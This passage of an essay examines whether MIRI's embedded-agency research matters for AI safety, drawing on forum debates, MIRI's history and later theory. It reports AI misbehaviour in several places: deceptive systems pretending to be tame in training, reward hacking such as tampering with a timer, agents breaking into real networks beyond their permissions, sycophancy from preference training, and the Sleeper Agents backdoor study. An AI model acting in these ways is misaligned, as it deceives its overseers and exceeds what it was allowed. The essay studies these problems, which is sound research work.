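Ngo's new position doesn't amount to support for MIRI's methods either. Neither Darwin nor Hegel wrote an equation for his subject like the one for momentum, and evidence from politics is very different from proofs about an agent's source code. Ngo could believe that agency has general principles and still agree with Shah that a theory of them couldn't be applied to machine learning in time. He also said he would have to reread his essay to work out exactly how close his new view was to the one he had criticised.

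## Whether AI developers need these problems solved

Developers would not need even a precise theory of embedded agents if they could build safe systems without one. One critic on LessWrong argued that if advanced AI comes from roughly today's methods, researchers should work on aligning neural networks rather than on writing down a perfectly aligned AI from scratch. A defender of MIRI's work replied that agent foundations had always been about clearing up confusion, but that MIRI had explained this badly. The defender thought both options were doomed and put more hope in approaches between the two.

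This reply covers what the research is for, but not what would go wrong if developers went without it. Demski and Garrabrant had chosen not to argue that point, but a forum user tried to in 2020.

### What an AI might fail to understand

*Classification of AI alignment research*, posted in July 2020 by the user philip_b, divides the field into three kinds of work: clearing up basic confusions, making AI systems of less than superhuman ability safe enough, and aligning AI that is much smarter than people. He was choosing which area to work in and wanted readers to correct his mistakes.

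He thought clearing up confusions was the most useful work. He estimated that a year spent making ordinary systems safe enough does 0.15 times as much to align superintelligent AI as a year spent clearing up confusions. He valued the practical work largely for its side effects. For example, someone who experiments with making neural networks cope with unfamiliar inputs also produces data about robustness in general and spends some time thinking about the theory.

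A commenter replied that some of the things researchers are confused about may simply be irrelevant, and suggested embedded agency as an example, though "with not much confidence". In response, philip_b listed what he feared from an AI whose designers had never worked out embedded agency:

- It couldn't modify itself safely.
- It wouldn't understand that others could kill, damage or modify it.
- Any AI it built would share its ignorance, and so would every later generation. He said he was unsure about this.
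- Because it was certain that nothing could harm it, it might be too dogmatic about how the world works, and fail if physics turned out to be strange. He was even less sure about this.
- It might do badly against very smart aliens, because it couldn't imagine that someone might predict its actions.

The commenter asked why these arguments didn't apply to humans. Evolution involved no understanding of embedded agency, but it produced people who seem to manage well enough as embedded agents. The commenter agreed that an AI system mustn't ignore that it is part of the world, but denied that its designers therefore had to clear up their own confusion about embedded agency.

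What a system has to learn is different from what its developers have to know. A child can learn to ride a bicycle even if neither the child nor the parent teaching them could write down the equations for balancing one. Similarly, a robot that falls often enough in training may learn to protect itself, whether or not its designers have a theory of agents that can be damaged.

The author called this a very good argument and gave up his claim that ignorance would pass from each AI to the next. He reasoned that humans understand embedded agency imperfectly, so if builders always passed on their ignorance, no AI could turn out well. He thought researchers could ignore that possibility, because nothing they did would matter if it were true. This is a reason not to plan around the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The evolution example does show that, because a process with no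 understanding produced creatures with some.

He still had a more modest worry. He thought that MIRI studies the simplest case, an agent that knows almost everything, and that its theories still break down in strange enough conditions. He therefore found it plausible that an AI that had learned about its own embeddedness through naive trial and error would break down too. Developers could train it on typical cases in which someone modifies it, but a nearly omnipotent AI would be in a very unusual situation. He suspected that developers would need to understand embedded agency better to design training that covered such cases, but said he didn't really know.

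A flaw in a theory of agency is weak evidence that a real system will fail. The spurious proof makes a program that chooses by searching for proofs choose wrongly, but people who have never heard of Löb's theorem take the $10 without difficulty. The worry about training doesn't depend on that inference, however. Any learned system may fail in situations unlike those it was trained on, and few situations would be less familiar than being far more powerful than ever before. The exchange includes no example of how a theory of embedded agents would help a developer decide which training cases to add.

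The two also disagreed about who would have to do the work. The commenter expected AI systems to be aligning their successors well before any of them became nearly omnipotent. If so, people would only have to align the systems that take over the research. But philip_b thought an AI that controlled most of humanity's resources would have to meet basically the same standard as a nearly omnipotent one, because if it were badly misaligned but too weak to cause a catastrophe, it would build a misaligned successor strong enough to cause one. The commenter agreed that people would need a strong guarantee by that stage.

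They disagree mainly about how much theory such a guarantee requires. The author believed that only proofs would suffice for a superintelligent agent, and a proof about an agent needs exact definitions of what the agent is and what its goals are. Someone who would accept extensive testing instead has much less reason to prioritise work on confusions.

### What evolution shows

Both sides of this argument cite evolution. Demski and Garrabrant agree with the critic that evolution produced human brains without any understanding of these problems. But they also cite it as a warning about mesa-optimisers, because evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things. Some people have even come to understand evolution and use that knowledge against it, for example by taking contraceptive pills.

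The two uses are compatible because one is about ability and the other is about goals. A taste for sugar is a simple example. When sweet food was scarce and mostly meant ripe fruit, people who liked it probably ate better and had more surviving children. Evolution didn't need to give them an understanding of nutrition or a wish to have descendants. People are now far better at getting sugar, but the same taste leads them to drink litres of cola, which does little for their reproductive success.

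The authors anticipate the objection that evolution has no goals, so humans can't have departed from them. They reply that it doesn't matter whether evolution really is an optimiser, because an agent that wanted to maximise reproductive fitness might use a process that looked like evolution. That answers the objection, but such an agent, if it had some foresight, would probably also look at what the process was producing and change its methods.

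In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope questions how much developers can learn from comparing AI training with human evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in an AI's abilities. Those who predict it often argue that evolution, a slow process, created a much faster one in the human brain, and that AI training will do the same. Pope replies that a developer who wanted to repeat what happened with humans, for the same reasons, would have to build an inner learning process whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

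A commenter later asked whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in words before it answers, had made evolution a better comparison again. Training produced the model, but the model now does some searching of its own when it is used. This restores part of the resemblance, though developers can still read the words and choose how long the model may reason.

Pope argues against a sudden jump in ability, whereas Demski and Garrabrant's argument requires only that a system's goals differ from the ones its developers intended. That could happen gradually, in a system no smarter than its makers. But Pope's point about supervision also weakens their evolution example. Evolution selects humans only by how many descendants they leave, and at 25 years per generation, a million years allows about 40,000 rounds of selection. Developers can check a model thousands of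 times in a single training run, and they can reward how it behaves as well as how it scores.

Animal breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness by choosing the animals that reacted least fearfully and aggressively to people. Within about six generations, some pups wagged their tails and licked the staff. Belyaev changed the foxes' temperament without a theory of how their minds worked or of embedded agency.

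This is encouraging for developers, but a very capable AI system, unlike the foxes, might know what they were looking for and could pretend to be tame. Demski and Garrabrant consider repeatedly pretending during training that training has ended, so the system can never be sure when it is really in use. They doubt this would be enough. Machine learning normally aims for good average performance, but a system waiting for a chance to misbehave could perform very well on average and still fail at the one moment when failure does the most harm.

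### Humans as the embedded agents

Another commenter under *Classification of AI alignment research* thought philip_b was defending embedded agency for the wrong reasons. The commenter saw the research as mainly a way to describe humans, not to design AI. To make an AI system pursue what people want, the commenter argued, its developers need a coherent account of what it means for a person, who is also part of the world, to want something.

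John Wentworth had made this argument in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*. The evolution example may show that a learned system can cope with being embedded, but it doesn't answer his argument, because people would be embedded even if their AI were as separate from the world as Alexei is. So the argument applies to any AI that has to act on human values, however its developers built it.

Wentworth describes a hypothetical AI that infers what its operator wants from keyboard input. Sometimes a cat walks across the keys, and the AI treats the result as an instruction. Its developers add a filter, which removes the cat's typing but also some puzzling, important messages from the operator. The AI might also seize the keyboard and type its own instructions. Voice recognition would work a little better but would eventually have similar problems. Nothing in the world corresponds exactly to a person's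 output, so an AI can't solve the problem by being uncertain about where that output channel is.

Several of his other examples pair a fact about people with a problem from the sequence:

| Fact about people | Difficulty for an AI that serves them | Problem in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| People sometimes drink in order to lose their inhibitions | Ignoring drunken choices would also ignore what they wanted while sober | Self-modification and robust delegation |
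| People can enjoy a meal less if they had to pass up something nearly as good | What they value depends on choices they didn't make | Counterfactuals |
| Someone plays a trivial game while wishing they were working | Neither wish is obviously the true one | Subsystem alignment |
| Wentworth once reversed a political opinion within about half an hour of hearing a new argument | The opinion an AI recorded may rest on faulty reasoning | Not knowing what follows from one's own beliefs |
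| People care about everyday objects, while physics describes quantum fields | The AI has to connect the two, and keep them connected if physics changes | Multi-level models and ontological crises |

One of the sequence's authors commented that they had mostly avoided mentioning AI in the cartoon and only hinted at it by drawing a robot. The author thought the four-part division was first presented at a workshop that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better, so the authors already had parallels with humans in mind. Wentworth's argument is therefore close to how the authors thought about the subject.

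The resemblance in the table doesn't show that developers have to solve the general problem first. Wentworth expects that fixing the difficulties one at a time would produce a tangle of patches, and that understanding embedded agents better would lead to substantial insights about human values. He points out that people have turned many useful intuitions into mathematics, including those about strategy, information and causes. He thinks anything people reason about successfully in practice probably has a mathematical framework.

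### Would common sense be enough?

A commenter who was preparing a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, almost certainly its editor, Shah, disagreed with Wentworth about the need for a theory. He expected developers to build systems with common sense, since most useful tasks require it, and thought common sense already handles most or all of the problems in Wentworth's post. For example, a human assistant can realise that the cat has been on the keyboard without needing a definition of an output channel.

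Shah thought developers would still have to get the system to use its common sense when it interprets instructions, and make sure it wasn't deceiving them. He thought giving instructions in ordinary language might solve the first problem automatically, and that the second had little to do with humans being embedded.

Wentworth replied that people can have an intuition without knowing how to build it into a machine. Shah thought the machine could learn it, as small children do, though they often take things too literally at first. He argued that training that rewards good predictions should produce common sense, because common sense improves predictions. For example, if somebody says "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce", a system that has to guess how many packets are in the bag will do better if it understands exaggeration.

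Their disagreement then narrowed to how the system would use its common sense. Wentworth imagined an AI whose objective refers to the keyboard. It could know that a cat had typed the latest message and still have no reason to prefer the operator's messages. Shah agreed, but said developers could train a system to follow instructions instead of giving it an explicit objective to maximise. Wentworth answered that the training data would still consist of what people typed or approved, so the system would predict it most accurately by predicting what a person at a keyboard will type, including the mistakes, rather than what the person really wants.

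Suppose people rate 1,000 answers, and in 50 cases they approve a flattering answer that they would have rejected if they had known more. A system that learned to predict their approval could match all 1,000 ratings, while a system that learned what they would want if they were better informed would match only 950. Training that rewards only accuracy in matching the ratings therefore favours the system that predicts approval.

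Shah thought the outcome would depend on more than accuracy. A detailed simulation of a person at a keyboard is very complex, so he expected training to find something simpler that takes less computation, such as a prediction of what the person wants. He stressed that this was an empirical claim. Nobody could know beforehand that it would work, and it might stop working if developers scaled up their systems far enough. But if evidence from increasingly powerful systems supported it, basic instruction-following could be enough. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

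People commenting on *Classification of AI alignment research* also raised the possibility that human values are not definite enough for a theory to describe. One commenter compared them to a cluster of data points, which can have an exact average and spread even when it is unclear whether a particular point belongs to it. Similarly, people may disagree about whether a log is a tree, but "tree" still refers to a real pattern, because people can learn about trees in general by studying a few. An AI could be aimed at the pattern behind a person's values even while its picture of that pattern was wrong, and improve the picture over time.

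Someone else objected that the same few examples can fit many different patterns. To choose between them, developers would need to tell a computer what counts as learning human values well, which they can't do without already referring to human values. They could avoid this circularity only with a theory of people as approximate agents, or with a method that learns the values and the standard for judging them at the same time. This is the best reason in the exchange for thinking that ordinary training might need help from theory, though it would matter less if Shah were right that the simplest pattern a system learns is usually the one people meant.

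### Evidence from language models

By 2026, companies had language-model agents that could carry out long programming and research tasks. Developers produced them through large-scale training, without a theory of embedded agency. Evolution had already suggested that capable agents could arise without such a theory, and these systems confirm it. They also show that confusion about counterfactuals need not keep a learned system from acting competently.

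Shah's prediction about common sense has also held up well. Today's models usually understand exaggeration and follow instructions in ordinary language, and ordinary training can make them surprisingly better at both. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from a 175-billion-parameter model without that training.

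Later research also supports Wentworth's worry. Researchers have found that people often prefer answers that agree with their own views, and that training on such preferences can make models more likely to give flattering answers instead of true ones, as in the invented ratings above. The models interpret what people mean correctly, but the ratings partly train them to win approval.

In 2025 and 2026, developers also continued to see *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer. Agents also exceeded their permissions. An agent that is supposed to attack only a practice network might break into a real company's computers.

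A critic of agent foundations can treat these as engineering failures, which developers should fix by isolating test systems properly, writing scores that are harder to cheat, and training agents to stay within their instructions. None of these fixes obviously requires solving the five-and-ten problem. A defender can reply that a sealed test environment is an attempt to put an agent in Alexei's position. The timer, the scoring program and the barriers around the test environment are all physical parts of the agent's world, so a capable agent may treat them as things it can change.

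The defender's description is accurate, but security engineers learned long ago, without a theory of agency, that programs can escape from sealed environments. To support the case for such a theory, the defender would have to show that it explains something about these failures that a security engineer would miss.

### A newcomer's reading of language models

A July 2026 LessWrong post uses the sequence to analyse language models and considers how closely they resemble AIXI. Its author, a self-described newcomer to the field, expects parts of the analysis to be wrong.

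Within one conversation, a language model resembles AIXI quite closely. Its inputs and outputs are well defined, and its internal workings usually stay separate from the text it responds to. Over a longer period, this separation breaks down. Companies train later models partly on conversations with earlier ones, and a model's answers change what people do, which can eventually affect politics and how companies develop AI. The author thinks language models are most like AIXI in how little they reason about or improve themselves, but expects this may change.

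The post then argues that language models are unreliable because they have no formal method for making decisions and no formal model of the world. This is its weakest step, because Demski and Garrabrant argue that the existing formal methods fail for embedded agents, so a language model that followed one of them wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. For instance, it would still be too small to hold an exact model of the world.

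Its survey of experiments is more useful, because several of them test problems from the sequence on real models. One concerns robustness to relative scale, Demski and Garrabrant's term for a design that doesn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful. Gao and colleagues trained a model against a second model that stood in for human judgement. As the trained model scored higher with this stand-in, its score on a more trustworthy measure rose and then fell.

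Critics can point out that researchers found and measured this effect with standard machine-learning methods, and that a developer could stop training near the peak. Defenders can answer that the experiment had a more trustworthy measure to compare against. If developers had such a measure for human values, they wouldn't need the stand-in.

Another experiment is a small-scale version of robust delegation. Researchers used a weak model's answers, including its errors, to train a stronger model. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

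share recovered = (W − w) / (S − w)

Here w is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers, and W is its score when it trains on the weak model's answers. If these are 60%, 80% and 75%, the strong model has recovered three-quarters of the gap, even though the weak model's answers were often wrong. In the actual experiments, strong models recovered a substantial part of the gap on language tasks, but much less on chess puzzles and on predicting which answers people prefer. Predicting preferences is the task closest to learning human values, so the results give some support to both sides.

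The post also cites the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, in which researchers gave models a hidden bad behaviour. Standard safety training failed to remove it, and sometimes taught the models to hide it better. This shows that good behaviour in tests can be misleading. But because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

The author concludes that experimental safety research deserves more investment, but doubts that anyone can give strong assurances about a system that wasn't designed to be formally verifiable, or can do so in time for advanced AI. That conclusion supports verifiable design, though the author admits this approach may not scale to the most capable systems. The conclusion doesn't establish that a theory of embedded agency is what is missing.

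### An observation that would separate the two sides

Checking whether ordinary safety training works worse when embeddedness matters would be more informative than counting failures. A count won't settle the argument, because critics can attribute each failure to poor engineering and defenders can say that the stakes in each success were too low to matter.

Researchers could give agents two sets of equally difficult tasks. The agents could break rules in both sets, but could affect their own scoring, code or copies only in the embedded set. The researchers would then train the agents to behave well on familiar tasks of both kinds and test them on new ones. Suppose agents break the rules in 10% of tasks of each kind before training. If the rate on new tasks drops to 1% for both kinds, embeddedness creates no special difficulty at that level of ability. If it drops to 1% for ordinary tasks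 but only to 8% for embedded ones, and the gap widens as the agents become more capable, then Demski and Garrabrant were right about where dualistic assumptions mislead developers.

The agents would have to be unable to tell these tests from real use. Otherwise, a low figure might only mean that they had detected the testing.

A wide gap would confirm the problem but wouldn't show that developers need theory to solve it. They might close the gap with more varied training, as Shah would probably expect. So the researchers would also need to compare two attempts to close it, one by a team using existing machine learning methods and one by a team using a method it had derived from a theory of embedded agents. If the second team's agents kept behaving well in new situations where the first team's did not, developers would have a practical reason to want the theory.

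## Whether the list of open problems led to solutions

Nobody could run the second of those comparisons in 2026, because no team appears to have derived a training method from a theory of embedded agents. One reader guessed in early 2020 that the problems of embedded agency were "way too deep" to resolve before machine learning produced an AI as good as an average programmer. The reader was commenting on issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah's regular digest of the field, and claimed to know nothing about machine learning and very little about AI safety, but something about how research usually goes. The reader allowed that MIRI might have a few tricks it hadn't shown the public.

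AI has probably passed that point. Anthropic reported in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure skill, since people may still choose the tasks and check the results. But Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit, also sees rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and thinks they can now run experiments automatically. None of the sequence's four problem areas has a generally accepted solution, so the reader's guess was right.

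The problems may have stayed open because they are very hard, because they are the wrong problems, or because too few people worked on them. We can't tell which from the lack of solutions alone.

### How MIRI judged the programme

Agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main concern when the sequence came out. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that it had focused on agent foundations from 2013, and then from 2017 to 2020 on new research directions that involved much more engineering. It kept most of this newer work private. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", referring to the engineering-heavy work rather than the sequence.

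A month earlier, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch had scored ten fields on how much they might help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch, who had worked on agent foundations as one of Garrabrant's co-authors on logical induction, gave it 3 out of 10 for helpfulness. He gave 8 to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and 1 to preference learning, the study of how to teach systems what people want. Agent foundations got 8 for educational value, the highest score of the ten, because he thought it was the most useful field for questioning assumptions that might be faulty. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

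Critch gave a low score for helpfulness partly because people could misuse the results. For example, a very good theory of human decisions might help advertisers control public opinion. But he thought work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, and supported this with a calculation. If AI systems will perform a risky operation a million times, and a single failure would be a catastrophe, we have to be about 99.99994% sure that each operation will be safe to be just 55% sure that all of them will be.

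Testing could hardly provide that much confidence. By a standard rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that failures are this rare takes about five million trials without a failure, under conditions like those of real use. But this calculation treats the operations as separate risks. A million copies of one system will tend to share their faults, so it may matter more whether their common design is sound.

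Critch also rated how neglected each field was. He gave agent foundations 8 out of 10 for 2020 and predicted 7 for 2030, so he didn't expect it to grow much. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in the field happened at MIRI, which had only a small staff working on it.

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and it kept the agent foundations team the same size during 2021 and 2022 without trying to expand it (MIRI, 2024). In a comment from around the end of that period or later, Bensinger described how the leadership decided what to support. MIRI would put everything it had into an idea that offered a significant amount of hope, and would make sure that somebody funded an idea that offered only "a tiny scrap of hope". Several research directions met the lower standard, but none met the higher one.

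This judgement covered the whole field of alignment, including MIRI's rivals. Bensinger added that, as far as he knew, Garrabrant saw embedded agency more as a cluster of related confusions than as an agenda. It is therefore a little unfair to criticise the sequence for not delivering on a plan it never offered. But funders and researchers still had to decide whether to spend years on the problems, and describing them as a cluster of confusions did little to help.

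By January 2024, MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. They made policy and public communication their priorities, and wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one answer of 52. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI was better suited to research, and suggested using its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulators.

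In June 2024, MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of the month. Its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided on a complete separation, citing time as the reason.

Lack of time can't have been the only reason. When MIRI (2024) posted the news on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to AI development, and that a halt is useful because people can use the extra years. The commenter asked why MIRI didn't sponsor research on problems that somebody will have to solve. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He thought it was good that the research existed.

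Another reason Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on it was that they believed people at today's level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment at all, and that humanity should first find ways to make people smarter. The commenter objected that those smarter people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to start from. That seems right if the work is sound, so the leaders' decision makes most sense if they also doubted the research.

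### What the authors did next

The team's departure took a lot of time away from research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the departure, and later on applying for grants and jobs. He opened an account where readers could pay him monthly, and commenters urged him to add options above $500. An organisation called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former team members but received only relatively small amounts.

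Demski planned to continue what he called the Tiling Agents programme, which is about when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep certain properties, such as those that make it safe. The agent might change nearly everything else about itself, so the problem is more about trust than copying. An agent can't predict in detail what a smarter version of itself will do, or it would already be that smart. It has to trust the new version on general grounds, such as knowing the new version's goals. Demski hoped the same theory would also explain when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

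He also criticised MIRI's secrecy, which he thought had slowed the research significantly because other people couldn't react to it. MIRI's researchers had always supposed that if they found something good enough, something would happen, but he never understood exactly what.

By mid-2026, Demski and Garrabrant had both moved to a new institution. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announced a group made up of Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They are working on how minds form concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. Gillen recommends *Embedded Agency* as the best way to understand most of their reasons for this work, so the team is still using the sequence, nearly eight years after it appeared, to introduce what they don't understand.

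Money is less of a problem now, at least for Resolution as a whole. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a $108 million base and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant covers all of Resolution's research, and agent foundations is one topic among many.

### Partial results

Gillen lists ten pieces of earlier work that the new team wants to build on. Six of them, including logical induction and reflective oracles, predate the sequence. The other four came out later, and three of those show the kind of progress researchers have made on Emmy's problems.

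Garrabrant's 2020 theory of Cartesian frames is about where an agent ends and its world begins. A frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell holds the outcome. At least two such tables describe Emmy and her twin. In one, Emmy picks a row, her twin's choice picks a column, and there are four possible outcomes. The other has only one column, because the two robots always act alike, so either both cooperate or both defect. The theory gives a precise way to compare the tables, but it doesn't determine which one Emmy should use, which was the original puzzle.

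Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in the same year, deals with agents too small to hold the true hypothesis. The sequence's Bayesian reasoner keeps swinging between "40% heads" and "60% heads" when the coin is fair. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold the hypothesis that the chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%, which is true of a fair coin. It then picks the action that does best in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

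Suppose somebody offers the agent a $1 ticket that pays $3 on heads. The agent buys it, because even if the chance of heads is only 40%, it gains 20 cents on average. If the ticket pays only $2.20, the agent refuses, because at 40% it would lose 12 cents on average, even though it would gain 10 cents on average if the coin were fair. So the agent gets a guarantee without knowing the exact truth, but misses some good bets. It still needs at least one true hypothesis, however vague.

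Kosoy and Appel found that, in some puzzles about predictors, the same approach leads an agent to act as an updateless agent would. This result modestly supports Bensinger's hunch that one idea might help with several of the sequence's problems.

The third result is the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization", which Hubinger wrote with Garrabrant and others. It analysed mesa-optimisers in detail, including deceptive ones. Hubinger later led the Sleeper Agents experiment, and this work is the clearest path from one of the sequence's problems to an experiment on real models. But the sequence deserves only some of the credit, because Demski and Garrabrant were already citing a draft of the paper and so were helping to spread an idea that others were developing.

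### Proving that AIXI fails

In 2018, the claim that AIXI breaks down as an embedded agent rested mostly on informal arguments. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state the alleged failures exactly and prove that they occur. Hutter invented AIXI, so he was unlikely to be looking for a reason to dismiss the theory.

They concentrate on a variant called Joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only what the environment sends back, whereas Joint AIXI predicts the entire history, including its own actions, as one sequence. Joint AIXI can therefore learn that its actions and its environment depend on each other.

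This matters for Emmy and her twin. Suppose an agent has learned to expect a 90% chance of matching its twin, whichever action it takes. With the payoffs used earlier for the two robots, it will value cooperating at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so it will cooperate, as evidential decision theory recommends. It would do the same for any chance of matching above two-thirds. But this kind of reasoning still goes wrong in the cosmic ray example.

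Wyeth and Hutter use Joint AIXI to show what goes wrong, not as a proposed solution. They show, for example, that it fails to learn some sequences that an adversary picks. A much simpler predictor, one that guesses whether the next digit will be 0 or 1, has a similar problem. If an opponent knows its method and always writes the other digit, the predictor will be wrong every time. The opponent's rule is simple, but the predictor can't use it to guess correctly, because changing the guess changes the digit.

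*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a framework for several agents that learn together, starts from the same idea of a joint history and finds another weakness in Joint AIXI. Joint AIXI considers only hypotheses whose probabilities a program could approach from below, by producing better and better lower estimates, possibly without ever knowing how close they are. But Joint AIXI's own behaviour probably can't be calculated even in this weak sense. So even if the world fits the agent's assumptions, their joint history might match none of its hypotheses.

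This is a precise version of the sequence's complaint about realizability. The agent's hypotheses may leave out the agent itself, which is slightly surprising, since one might expect the true hypothesis to be missing because the world is so large.

The two papers are good evidence that theorists outside MIRI take the problem seriously. Hutter works at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, and agents that learn alongside each other are a common subject in machine learning. The papers are weaker evidence that the sequence caused this research, because Hutter had already co-written a paper on agents inside their environments in 2015. Both papers mainly describe how Joint AIXI fails. Knowing exactly how a theory fails helps people repair it, because they can check a proposed repair against the proof. But a critic could fairly say that seven years was a long time to wait for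 a better description of the problem.

### A subject without experiments

Proofs like these are hard to count as progress when people disagree about what kind of subject agent foundations is. Alex Altair, who works in the field, took up that question in an August 2025 LessWrong essay, "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science". Mathematicians can study any structure, whether or not it corresponds to anything real, while scientists look for theories to explain what they have observed. Altair wants to understand powerful agents as real things, but they don't exist yet, and he studies them almost entirely by proving theorems.

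People often ask him what experiments he plans to do. He finds this as odd as being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He can't experiment on powerful agents, and he wouldn't want to, since he expects them to be deadly by default. He also thinks today's models don't show what he wants to understand. In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents and need to make better sense of it.

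Altair's main comparison is with the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what machines can and can't compute, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done the same if they had needed to, without knowing about transistors.

A long reply on LessWrong disputes nearly all of this. The critic argues that experiments show whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real. Elegance is a poor guide, because people remember the elegant theories that proved useful and forget the far larger number that didn't. The critic adds that researchers already have two kinds of partial agent to study, people and AI models. If a theory explains nothing about either, the critic sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI systems, which may be just as messy. The critic also suggests that computation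 might be a rare case of an everyday idea that has a simple exact definition.

Someone else defended Altair by listing discoveries that began with pure thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Galileo's on relative motion. They added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a low success rate is not a reason to single out theory. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded because people later tested them.

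Turing's example supports Altair less than it seems to, because Turing did have something to observe. His paper analyses what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. But his example also shows how theorists can check a definition without an experiment. Alonzo Church had defined computation in a very different way, and the two definitions covered the same functions. That agreement helped persuade mathematicians that they had found the right concept. Altair would have similar evidence if several researchers started from different ideas of an agent and arrived at equivalent definitions. He admits that the field is still unsure which mathematical objects it should be studying.

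His other comparison is with nuclear physicists, who got their first reactions and explosions mostly right. But they had far more than theory to go on. Enrico Fermi's group built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the one that sustained a chain reaction in 1942. When physicists lacked a crucial measurement, they could be badly wrong. The Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

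### A bad map, hard problems or too few people

Altair ends by suggesting that the field might succeed if it had as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology. It has arguably had too few. A small team at MIRI did perhaps half of the work, but MIRI didn't try to enlarge the team and kept much of its research secret, and the team lost its place there in 2024. The new group has five people. Resolution's money makes it possible to find out whether more researchers would help, but Resolution reports a shortage of experienced ones. It doesn't currently plan to train beginners, although Gillen hopes to hire interns and junior researchers for his team later.

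AI might make up for some of the missing people. But Resolution notes that research takes judgement about which theorems to prove, that current models have less of it than the best human researchers, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. That would be a particular problem for embedded agency, because so much of the work is looking for the right definitions. If AI made proofs easy to produce, it would still help someone who chains forward as Garrabrant does, though he would have to choose which of the many new theorems to study. Gillen isn't sure how much AI will speed up the team's research.

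The partial results fit the view that the problems are hard. Cartesian frames describe the boundary problem exactly but leave the choice of boundary open, and infra-Bayesian agents still need a true hypothesis, though it can be vague. Both approaches made real progress but left a recognisable part of the original problem unsolved. If the problems were meaningless, it would be surprising for so many attempts to get stuck on the same few difficulties.

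A poorly chosen list of problems could be hard to tell from a good one for a while. The sequence might describe genuine puzzles that have little to do with AI safety, in which case researchers could solve several of them without making AI safer. Some people who are hopeful about theory already favour other approaches. One commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about the research MIRI used to fund, but was optimistic about singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. If the theories that end up helping developers come mainly from such work, and owe nothing to the sequence's puzzles about embedded agents, that would be good evidence that the list was poorly chosen.

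The two sides would also measure progress differently, though a change of opinion like Ngo's wouldn't satisfy either. Shah would presumably look for a theory that changes how developers build real systems, and by that standard there has been no progress. Resolution's founders, who are friendly to theory, write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. Altair would accept theorems about the right concepts, which might come long before anyone could use them.

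A successful prediction about existing models should impress both Shah and Altair. Suppose a theorist used Demski's work on trust to predict which safety rules a coding agent will keep when allowed to rewrite its own instructions, and an ordinary machine-learning team predicted something else. If the theorist was right, Shah would have evidence about real systems, and Altair could hardly object. If the theorist was wrong, Altair could still say that today's models aren't the agents he has in mind, but that defence gets harder to accept as AI agents work for longer on their own and start tampering with their own tests.

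The critics and the researchers now largely agree that the value of this work depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. Garrabrant had said from the start that agent foundations would be more useful if advanced AI was far away. Gillen writes that his team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI comes soon, and that slowing or stopping the race to build it is generally more important. He still wants to keep working on the problems, which is a sensible use of a few people's time if there is a fair chance that AI will take longer than expected or that governments will delay it.
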